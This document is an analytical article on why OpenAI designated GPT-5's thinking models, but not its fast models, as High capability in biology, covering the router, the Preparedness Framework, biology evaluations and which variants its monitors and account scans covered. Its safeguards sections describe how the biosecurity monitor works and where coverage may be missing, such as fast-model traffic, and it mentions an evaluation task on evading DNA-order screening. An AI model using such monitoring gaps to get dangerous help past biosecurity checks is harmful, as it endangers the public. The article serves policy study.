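# OpenAI's High biology designation for GPT-5's thinking models but not its fast models

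## GPT-5's models, its router and OpenAI's High threshold for biology

GPT-5 is a family of language models that OpenAI released on August 7, 2025. Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, saw a single product, but software called a router picked a model for each message. The family included a fast model, gpt-5-main, that answered most messages, a slower "thinking" model, gpt-5-thinking, that reasoned at length before it answered, and smaller versions of both. On the day of the release, OpenAI announced that it would treat gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level in its safety policy for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It did so as a precaution, without proof that the model had reached that level, and did not name gpt-5-main in the decision.

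A ChatGPT user may not know which of the two models will answer a question, and the next message may go to the other one. Whether it makes sense to designate only one of them as High depends partly on how the models and router work together, and partly on what OpenAI's policy requires it to assess.

### The six variants

The variants' names come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety tests and pairs each variant with an older model. Some variants were available in ChatGPT, some through the API (which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software), and some through both.

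| Variant | Predecessor | In ChatGPT | In the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | Yes, for most messages | Yes, as gpt-5-chat-latest |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Yes, after a usage limit | Not listed |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Yes, through the router or by choice | Yes, as gpt-5 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Yes, after a usage limit | Yes, as gpt-5-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | Not listed | Yes, as gpt-5-nano |
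| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | Yes, for Pro and Team subscribers | Not listed |

OpenAI trains the thinking models to produce a long chain of reasoning before they reply, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses extra computing power to run several lines of reasoning in parallel, and OpenAI did not train it separately.

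OpenAI's system card mentions API access only for the thinking models, but *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) states that developers could also use ChatGPT's fast, non-reasoning model, at the same price as the full thinking model. Developers could set the thinking model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before answering, to minimal, low, medium or high. OpenAI specified that the thinking model at minimal effort is still a different model from the fast one in ChatGPT. A developer who wanted a quick answer could therefore choose either the thinking model, which OpenAI had designated High, or the fast model, which it had not, without going through the router.

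The gap between the two models varies by task. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking got 55 percent right without web access and gpt-5-main got 46 percent. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, OpenAI reports 46.2 percent for gpt-5-thinking and 25.5 percent for gpt-5-main. GPT-4o, the model that gpt-5-main replaced, scored zero. Neither test measures help with biological weapons, but the HealthBench Hard results suggest that the fast model was a good deal more capable than its predecessor.

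### How the router chooses

In ChatGPT, the router chooses whether gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking answers a user's message based on four kinds of signal: the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools such as web search, and the user's explicit intent. OpenAI's example of explicit intent is a prompt that includes the words "think hard about this". The four signals don't include how dangerous the request is.

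OpenAI keeps training the router on live data, including when users switch models by hand, how often they prefer one answer to another, and measured correctness. The boundary between messages sent to the fast model and those sent to the thinking model can therefore move after release, and it did so almost immediately. On August 8 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had not worked for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In the same post, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised changes to the decision boundary and more openness about which model was answering.

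ChatGPT also switches models when a user reaches a usage limit, replacing each model with a mini version. At launch, free accounts got 10 GPT-5 messages every five hours and one GPT-5 Thinking message a day, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025). Subscribers to Plus, the cheapest paid plan BGR covered, got 80 GPT-5 messages every three hours before ChatGPT moved them to the mini model.

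Paying users could also bypass the router. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), they could select "GPT-5 Thinking" in the model menu from the first day, while everyone else could only influence the router through the wording of a prompt or use a small allowance. By August 13 Altman had announced three settings, Auto, Fast and Thinking, as BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports. Auto left the choice to the router. The new limit for Thinking was 3,000 messages a week, after which ChatGPT switched the user to the smaller thinking model, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

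In the move to GPT-5, OpenAI switched existing o3 conversations to GPT-5 Thinking and o4-mini conversations to plain GPT-5, according to release notes that Willison (2025) quoted. For users who had chosen o4-mini, which always reasoned, the router now determined whether their chats used reasoning.

OpenAI described this design as temporary and planned to merge the abilities into a single model "in the near future", but the switching lasted well into 2026. OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still describes automatic switching from the fast model, by then named Instant, to the thinking model, and the use of a mini model once a user reaches the usage limit.

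### What the Preparedness Framework requires

High is a level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company uses to assess whether a model could enable severe harm and to decide what safeguards it needs. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the second version, dated April 15, 2025, OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

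Before the 2025 version, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical. It could release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, a rule it restated in its system card for o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model. The 2025 version dropped the two lower grades and allows OpenAI to release a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the area, not a complete layman. "Counterfactual" means that the help must let such a person do more than they could have done with the tools of 2021. The next level up is Critical, which a model reaches if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US health authorities'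 most serious class, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can engineer or synthesize a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's tests for these levels try to measure the most an attacker could get out of a model. Testers use the highest-capability settings, the best available supporting software and, where necessary, a "helpful-only" version trained without the usual refusals. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound because better techniques may appear later.

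A designation starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company. The group judges the evidence as a whole and is not bound by the scores. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as expert probing or laboratory trials. If it decides the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report describes how misuse could happen and how well the planned protections would work.

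The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may act without the group. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees this process, and the board can reverse a decision.

The group's listed options do not include treating a model as High without finding that it is High, though OpenAI presents the list as open-ended. The closest provision is a promise to start work on safeguards when a system seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination. OpenAI went further with its designations of July and August 2025, activating the full safeguards because the models might have reached the High threshold.

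In biology, a High designation requires security controls that protect the model from theft and tampering, and safeguards against misuse that must be in place before release. OpenAI can argue that the safeguards are sufficient by showing that users cannot draw out the dangerous capability, that monitoring stops them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. It expects to reuse many of these protections from one release to the next.

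The framework is less clear about exactly what has to go through this process. OpenAI wrote that it applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risk. Its examples include every frontier model that it plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and major new features for an existing model. Elsewhere the framework uses different terms, defining the High threshold by what "the model" can do and requiring safeguards for "covered systems".

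GPT-5 fits all of these terms, since it was one deployment that contained several models and OpenAI called it a "unified system". The framework has no rule for a product that combines models of different strength, so its text seems to allow OpenAI to assess either the whole product or each model. Under a footnote, versions that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses from a model it has found to be below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

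A model can therefore lack a High designation for different reasons. OpenAI may have tested it and found it below the threshold, or may have judged that it had no plausible chance of reaching the threshold and so never started the full procedure. These are very different grounds for confidence, and the missing label alone does not show which one applies.

### From o3 to ChatGPT agent

In April 2025, o3 and o4-mini became the first models to go through the new procedure. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither reached High in any area, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. They came close in biology, where OpenAI found that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and considered its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. On questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, nearly all the models that OpenAI plotted beat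 63 percent, the 80th percentile for PhD experts, though none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. On a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting, even GPT-4o, the fast model that gpt-5-main later replaced, scored above the human average of 40 percent. Because neither model reached High, o3 needed no Safeguards Report, although OpenAI put some protections in place anyway. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, predicted in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that some of o3's successors would reach High.

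OpenAI made its first High designation in biology on July 17, 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web, run code and use a person's files to carry out tasks. Its model came from the same family as o3. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help novices. It argued that its models were already near the High threshold, and that several recent gains, each of which looked minor, could together carry a model past it. The test results were consistent with a small gain. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found the agent roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that benefited from finding and combining many sources. On ten advanced biology questions that depended on literature search, and that o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly, against o3's average of 1.5. Seven outside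 experts who tried a helpful-only version thought it could greatly speed up people with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that its mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. Much of the improvement thus came from the model's use of tools, and OpenAI's wording reflected this by treating "this launch" as High. Three weeks later, in the introduction to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI cited ChatGPT agent as its precedent but applied the designation to a model, gpt-5-thinking.

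## August 2025: what OpenAI designated and on what evidence

OpenAI described the High designation in several places on August 7, 2025, and the wording varies. The system card's introduction treats gpt-5-thinking as High, while its biology section treats "this launch" as High. Its safeguards section cites the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation to treat "the release of gpt-5-thinking" that way. The launch announcement names only the thinking model.

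"This launch" seems to mean only the thinking models, although OpenAI released all the GPT-5 models together. The next sentences refer to "this model" in the singular and to future updates to gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had also used almost the same sentence three weeks earlier in its *ChatGPT agent* system card, so it may have reused the wording. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also supports this reading, because it calls GPT-5.5 Instant the first of the company's fast Instant models that it was treating as High.

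### The status of each variant

The designation explicitly covers gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking run with parallel reasoning. OpenAI did not repeat its general safety tests in that setting and treated the results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies". It did run biology tests in that setting, because parallel reasoning can raise some scores and gpt-5-thinking was already close to the High threshold.

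OpenAI did not state whether the other four variants were High, below High or not assessed.

| Variant | Status in biology | Biology results in OpenAI's written findings |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | High | Five internal tests and an outside assessment |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | High | OpenAI tested it but describes no separate result |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Not stated, though OpenAI applied the biology safeguards | None |
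| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Not stated | None |
| gpt-5-main | Not stated | None |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Not stated | None |

OpenAI was clearer about cybersecurity, where it found that the GPT-5 "model series", which includes gpt-5-main, did not meet the High threshold. It made no equivalent statement for biology, where its conclusion covered a single model. For AI self-improvement, it stated only that gpt-5-thinking fell short of High.

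A finding of "not High" extends to a whole family of models more easily than a finding of "High". If the strongest model falls below a threshold, the weaker ones presumably do too, but if the strongest model is High, the others could be on either side. However, it is hard to know which model is strongest. On OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of five simulated network attacks, gpt-5-thinking made 30 attempts at each scenario without hints and solved none. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario twice without hints, and with hints it became the first model to break into a simulated online retailer. OpenAI thought the smaller model probably did better because it typically worked at greater length. The company ran these scenarios on o3, ChatGPT agent and the two GPT-5 thinking models, so no Cyber Range result for gpt-5-main supports the finding about the series.

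### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking had reached the High threshold. It judged the model to be "on the cusp", as it had judged o3 in April, but it had not designated o3 as High. It designated gpt-5-thinking in August mainly to prepare the organization for future updates to the model, which might be more capable.

In August, OpenAI relied mainly on capabilities its models might gain next, whereas for ChatGPT agent in July it had relied on gains they had already made. In the launch announcement, it likewise wrote that it was activating the safeguards "now" to be readier when such capabilities arrived.

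This makes some practical sense, because a company that switches on a new monitoring system only when a model clearly needs it will have had no chance to find the system's faults. But the argument is about successors to one model, so it is unclear whether OpenAI expected later versions of gpt-5-main to approach the threshold too.

The evidence for the combined "biological and chemical" category came entirely from biology, and OpenAI's list of evaluations for the category contains no chemistry test. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the results as indicators for both.

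### OpenAI's five biology tests

OpenAI ran five tests of its own. Where relevant, it used a helpful-only version of the model, supporting software and different prompts. It also allowed longer answers than developers could select in the API.

| Test | Questions | Human baseline | OpenAI's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Long answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Helpful-only gpt-5-thinking seems able to combine information on all five stages |
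| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions with images | Median expert: 22.1% | All models above the baseline |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions | Median expert: 42%; expert consensus: 54% | All models below both |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Unpublished multiple-choice questions | 80th-percentile PhD expert: 63%; expert consensus: 80% | All models above 63%, none above 80%; o3 highest |
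| TroubleshootingBench | Three questions on each of 52 lab protocols | 80th-percentile PhD expert: 36.4% | gpt-5-thinking highest, one point above o3 |

The long-form questions test the threat most directly. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and they cover an attack from the idea through obtaining, growing and preparing an agent to releasing it. An older OpenAI model, o1-preview, graded the answers after OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's. The finding is the vaguest of the five, with no human score for comparison. It also wasn't new, because OpenAI had reported in July that both ChatGPT agent and o3 scored above 20 percent on every stage when they could browse the web.

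The virology questions, which test whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments, came from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. For GPT-5, OpenAI followed SecureBio's recommendation and replaced the single-answer version with a harder one in which a model can pick several answers. The human baseline therefore fell from the 40 percent OpenAI reported in July to 22.1 percent, and GPT-4o's above-average score on the older version can't be compared directly with the August results.

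Human experts still outscored the models on ProtocolQA, a set of questions from the research organization FutureHouse about published laboratory procedures. Each question introduces a serious error into a procedure, describes the failed result and asks how to fix it. The original questions were multiple choice, but OpenAI required short written answers, which are harder to guess. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience set the human baseline. Among the models, ChatGPT agent with web browsing scored highest, not gpt-5-thinking.

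The last two tests concern knowledge that people usually learn through lab work. Some of the tacit knowledge questions require knowing people in the field or tracking down whoever wrote the relevant papers, while others have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure. No GPT-5 model beat o3 on the tacit knowledge questions. TroubleshootingBench was a newer attempt to measure the same kind of skill with material a model could not have found online. Scientists wrote out procedures they had personally used, changed several steps if a procedure came from a publication, and introduced subtle mistakes. Twelve other PhD experts answered the questions to set the baseline.

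gpt-5-thinking's lead of one percentage point on TroubleshootingBench is tiny. The test has 156 questions, so one point is the equivalent of one or two answers. OpenAI also cautioned that its error margins can be too narrow for small tests, because they reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts but not all of the variation between questions.

The bigger limitation is that these tests compare models with experts, while the High threshold is about novices. None of the five has inexperienced people attempt a task with and without the model. A model that outperforms virologists at troubleshooting might help a novice a great deal, or the novice might still fail for lack of practical skill, so it is not surprising that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, had raised a related problem in July, writing in *ChatGPT Agent evals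 and safeguards* (2025) that it was very unclear how OpenAI thought test results translated into risk, or what results would concern the company.

### SecureBio's comparison with o3

SecureBio also tested gpt-5-thinking before its release and compared it with o3. It ran each evaluation ten times through the API. OpenAI published the average scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests:

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
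|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only | 46.0% | 44.8% | Not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

The experts answered questions chosen to match their specialties, yet o3 and gpt-5-thinking both scored much higher. The largest gap between the two models was on the pathogen test, where o3 led by 4.6 points. gpt-5-thinking's largest lead over o3 was 3.5 points on World Class Biology, which covers expertise that very few scientists have. xAI's Grok 4 scored between 45 and 52 percent on three of these tests and 37.4 percent on World Class Biology.

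These scores are limited evidence of danger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later model, explains that the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The pathogen test is closer to the threat because it focuses on organisms that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons, but it too tests knowledge of laboratory methods.

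gpt-5-thinking did not outperform o3 overall on SecureBio's practical tasks either, which were closer to real work. SecureBio used helpful-only versions of both models because the normal gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt. On designing DNA fragments, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.975 and o3 scored 1.000. When the task also required evading the screening that DNA suppliers use, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.579 and o3 scored 0.493. On programming a laboratory robot, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15, while o3 and the human baseline both scored 0.22. On a long task about designing plasmids, the loops of DNA that researchers use to carry genes, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830. SecureBio's specialists also questioned the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking by hand and found it broadly similar to o3.

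Unexpectedly, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored lower than the normal version on four of the five knowledge tests. On the pathogen test it got 42.9 percent, almost 11 points lower. SecureBio saw few or no refusals on these tests, so removing refusals could do little to raise the scores. The result suggests that a helpful-only model is not always the best measure of a model's full ability, although SecureBio tested versions from different dates, which may account for some of the gap.

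Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, also evaluated the model's biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI's system card includes the UK institute's findings on the safeguards but no capability results from either body.

### Why o3's scores matter

OpenAI designated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology but not o3, even though the two models scored about the same on nearly every biology test where it compared them. Test scores therefore cannot explain the different treatment. Between April and July, OpenAI had changed how it handled uncertainty near the threshold.

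OpenAI may also have been wrong not to designate o3 as High, which would make the designation of gpt-5-thinking a late correction. Stein-Perlman argued in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* that OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in its earlier models. o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI had never explained why it thought such a model gave no meaningful help.

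The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also saw little or no change in the biology results in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025). He quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who complained that the company could have measured the risk more accurately. Earlier in August, OpenAI had released gpt-oss, a pair of weaker models that anyone could download and retrain. Before the release, it had trained a "bio max" version to see how dangerous they could become. OpenAI ran the same biology tests on GPT-5 but did not create a similar version. Adler suggested that this might be one reason OpenAI had no definitive evidence.

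Adler's criticism has merit, because a company that doesn't run its most demanding test can't learn much from the lack of a clear result. But the two cases differ, since an attacker can retrain a downloaded model but has no such access to a model that runs only on OpenAI's computers. Mowshowitz accepted that distinction but still wanted OpenAI to run the test, at the latest before it let customers fine-tune GPT-5.

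Acting before the evidence is conclusive has clear advantages in biology, where conclusive evidence might require a long laboratory trial or come from an actual attack. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised this approach in *Risky Business*, its analysis of the ChatGPT agent release, and recommended that other developers adopt it. OpenAI was also right to expect later models to be stronger. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a later OpenAI model scored 68 percent on World-Class Bio, about 20 points more than gpt-5-thinking.

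Because the designation was precautionary, it does not show that gpt-5-thinking was more dangerous than o3, nor does the lack of a designation for gpt-5-main show that it was much less dangerous than gpt-5-thinking.

### The missing evidence on the fast models

OpenAI said its GPT-5 system card focused mainly on gpt-5-thinking and the fast model, gpt-5-main. It published results for gpt-5-main on disallowed content, jailbreaks, flattery, factual errors and health, but its written biology findings contain no score for gpt-5-main or gpt-5-main-mini. The only GPT-5 model SecureBio tested was gpt-5-thinking, in its normal and helpful-only versions.

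OpenAI also did not state a decision about the fast models in the card. It did not write that gpt-5-main was below High in biology, that gpt-5-main had no plausible chance of reaching High, or that the results for gpt-5-thinking made a separate assessment unnecessary. Scores alone would not replace a stated decision, because a designation does not follow automatically from them.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI considered gpt-5-main clearly weaker than a model that was itself only near the threshold. OpenAI openly made a similar argument in 2026, when it said it had skipped the AI self-improvement tests for GPT-5.5 Instant because that model was less capable than the corresponding thinking model. The argument would have been reasonable in August 2025 too, but results from other subjects only partly support it.

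gpt-5-main scored 25.5 percent on HealthBench Hard, below o3's 31.6 percent and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 40.3 percent. But OpenAI found that on three measures of serious health errors, such as failing to tell a user that a situation may be urgent, gpt-5-main did better than all of OpenAI's previous models, including those that reason. On SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right, less than half of gpt-5-main's score, yet OpenAI applied the biology safeguards to gpt-5-thinking-mini. Biology troubleshooting requires both knowledge and reasoning, so these scores don't show where gpt-5-main would rank on it.

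In May 2026, OpenAI published the kind of evidence that is missing here when it reported written findings for GPT-5.5 Instant on four of the five biology tests. The model scored below both the comparison models and the expert baseline of 36.4 percent on TroubleshootingBench, but OpenAI still treated it as High. By that later standard, a low score for gpt-5-main in August 2025 would not have been enough to rule out a High designation.

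## August 2025: which GPT-5 models the biology safeguards covered

For most GPT-5 variants, OpenAI never said whether the High biology designation applied, but it was more specific about its biology safeguards. It said automated monitoring covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-thinking-pro and gpt-5-thinking-mini. It did not mention gpt-5-main, gpt-5-main-mini or gpt-5-thinking-nano in that statement or in its descriptions of most other biology safeguards.

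### Coverage by variant

| Safeguard | gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-thinking-nano | gpt-5-main and gpt-5-main-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-completions, a general form of safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on categories of biological threat | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Two-stage monitor that can block an answer | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
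| Scans of conversations to find and ban dangerous users | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Extra biology checks in the API | Yes, for gpt-5-thinking | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Less restricted version for vetted researchers | Planned | Planned | Not named | Not named |
| Protection of the model against theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Not named" means only that OpenAI didn't mention the variant when it described the safeguard, so the monitor may still have run on the fast model. Seven weeks before the release, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it had monitors for suspicious biological activity "across all product surfaces with frontier models". That phrase could cover all activity in ChatGPT or only the traffic to the most advanced models. The August list is more precise and probably a better guide, but it does not rule out a monitor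 on gpt-5-main.

A model did not need a High designation to get these protections. OpenAI applied them to gpt-5-thinking-mini without stating a designation for it, and by June had used early versions of the protections on o3 to improve monitoring and human review.

OpenAI did not explain why it included gpt-5-thinking-mini and not gpt-5-thinking-nano, but their test scores suggest a reason. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reports 85.7 percent for gpt-5-thinking, 82.3 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 71.2 percent for gpt-5-thinking-nano. The mini model scored close to o3's 83.3 percent, while the nano model was well behind. OpenAI did not include gpt-5-main in that comparison.

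### Safety training

Safe-completions is the only safeguard against misuse that OpenAI describes for every GPT-5 model. This training focuses on whether the model's answer is safe, whereas older training focused on whether the user's request was acceptable.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of the older approach with o3, which OpenAI had trained either to comply with a request or to refuse it. When asked in neutral, technical language for the electrical details of a device that ignites fireworks from a distance, o3 answered in full, but it refused when asked for the same details more bluntly. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request was neutral, but it referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. Biology has many requests of this kind, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask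 the same question.

In the first stage of training, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request along with the relevant safety policy, and records the model's reasoning about the policy and its answer. In the second stage, OpenAI removes the policy from the request and trains the new model to reproduce both. These examples teach the new model to answer harmless requests fully, give only general information when the details would be risky, and refuse with an explanation and alternatives when no part of the request is safe.

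The next stage is reinforcement learning. Automated graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and for helpfulness (*h*), and the model's reward is the product of the two:

*r* = *h* × *s*

In an example with invented numbers, complete instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, so the reward is 0.1. A safe, general explanation scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, so the reward is 0.6. The model therefore earns the highest reward by giving the most helpful answer the policy allows.

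The evidence that safe-completion training makes models safer in biology is mixed. Yuan and colleagues tested models on 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some harmless ones. In a controlled experiment with two models that differed only in their safety training, safe-completions raised helpfulness by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 4, but the share of safe answers was about the same as with refusal training. gpt-5-thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, and a grading model rated 14.7 percent of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. However, gpt-5-thinking and o3 differ in many other ways, so safe-completions may not account for the whole improvement.

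Yuan and colleagues report no results for gpt-5-main. OpenAI says in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter companion to the paper, that it used the method in both its chat and reasoning models. The published method teaches a model to reason about the safety policy before it answers, but gpt-5-main is not a reasoning model, and OpenAI did not explain how it adapted that step. The training still seems to have helped, since OpenAI credits it for gpt-5-main's improvement over GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice.

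gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini also received training specific to biology, based on three categories of content:

- **Biological weaponization** is help that has almost no legitimate use, such as advice on evading the screening of DNA orders.
- **High-risk dual-use biology** is help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, grow, stabilize or release a self-replicating biological agent. Vaccine research can fall into this category.
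- **Low-risk dual-use biology** is general scientific explanation that would not directly equip anyone to do the laboratory work.

OpenAI trained the two models to refuse all requests for weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help with dual-use topics. It did not say that it had trained gpt-5-main, the fast model, on these categories. That model may have learned some of the same rules through safe-completions, because OpenAI's policy on illicit behavior also covers biological risks.

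### The monitor and account bans

OpenAI expected some dangerous answers to get past this training, so it added checks outside the model. In the threat model it drew up for ChatGPT agent and reused for GPT-5, an attacker has to question a model persistently over weeks or months to cause severe harm. That gives OpenAI the chance to notice the pattern and ban the user, as well as to block individual answers.

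The two-stage monitor does the blocking. First, a small, fast model called a topical classifier decides whether a piece of text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides which threat category the text belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. The monitor checks the user's messages, the GPT-5 model's use of external tools and its final answer.

OpenAI used the same monitor for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent and did not test it again. The monitor works on the text of a conversation, so its published design does not limit it to answers from a thinking model.

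Account enforcement works more slowly. OpenAI scans conversations with gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biology experts, decide whom to ban. They also look for banned users who return under new accounts, and in extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested the process on two days of traffic from people it had asked to attack the system. The process queued everyone active in that period for human review, and staff banned their accounts.

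If the scans leave out the fast model, reviewers could miss part of a user's behavior, such as weeks of background questions to gpt-5-main from someone who only occasionally uses gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI does not say whether a suspicious message to the thinking model leads reviewers to look at the user's other conversations.

### Extra checks in the API

GPT-5 was the first release in which OpenAI gave developers API access to a model it treated as High in biology. API access poses a particular problem because a developer's app may have thousands of users, and OpenAI can't easily tell whether a dangerous request comes from the developer or one of those users.

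To separate the two, OpenAI introduced a field called safety_identifier, in which developers send a unique code for each user. OpenAI recommends making the code by hashing a username or email address, which hides the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, developers can send a session ID instead. The field replaced an older one called "user".

Developers did not have to use the safety_identifier field, but if OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend the field and could cut off a developer who declined. Once a developer used it, OpenAI could hold back answers to a suspicious user until the monitor had checked them, or ban only that user. In other cases, it might run the monitor while the model was still writing and interrupt a dangerous answer. It could also require identity or payment information before giving a developer access to gpt-5-thinking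 or gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI also screened answers for biological and chemical risks, even when a customer's contract forbade storing them.

According to an OpenAI guide for developers, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organization whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning by email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to GPT-5. For a serious violation, OpenAI may also block an individual user's identifier, which it currently has no way to unblock.

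The guide refers only to "GPT-5", which could mean either the thinking model, called gpt-5 in the API, or the whole family. It is therefore unclear whether the process covers gpt-5-nano or gpt-5-chat-latest, the API version of the fast model. The system card does not settle this, since its description of the identifiers and identity checks mentions only gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI did reserve the right to suspend a developer's access to all the GPT-5 models for trying to get around the biology safeguards.

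OpenAI was also building a program that would give some vetted life science researchers a less restricted version of gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. This version would answer dual-use questions in detail but still block help with weapons.

### One question, three paths

Suppose a student asks ChatGPT why flu vaccines change every year. Any GPT-5 model should answer this harmless question, but the checks OpenAI describes depend on which model answers.

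The router will probably treat this as a simple question and send it to gpt-5-main, the fast model. Safe-completions training influences the answer, and OpenAI's general usage policies apply. OpenAI describes no further biology check for this model. It is unknown whether the topical classifier is applied to the question, whether the reasoning monitor could block the answer, or whether the scans for dangerous users include the conversation.

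If the student adds "think hard about this", the router is more likely to choose gpt-5-thinking, and a paying user can select it directly. The topical classifier should recognize the subject as biology and pass the text to the reasoning monitor. The monitor should classify the answer as no more than a general explanation and allow it. The scans for dangerous users also cover the conversation. The student may notice nothing, although OpenAI's later help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, warns that a check can delay an answer and that some answers may not appear.

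Once the student reaches a usage limit, a mini model takes over, and the checks depend on which one. If gpt-5-thinking-mini replaces gpt-5-thinking, the monitor and scans still apply. If gpt-5-main-mini replaces gpt-5-main, safe-completions is again the only check that OpenAI describes. The student may be unable to tell which model has taken over, because OpenAI told free users only that they would move to "GPT-5 mini".

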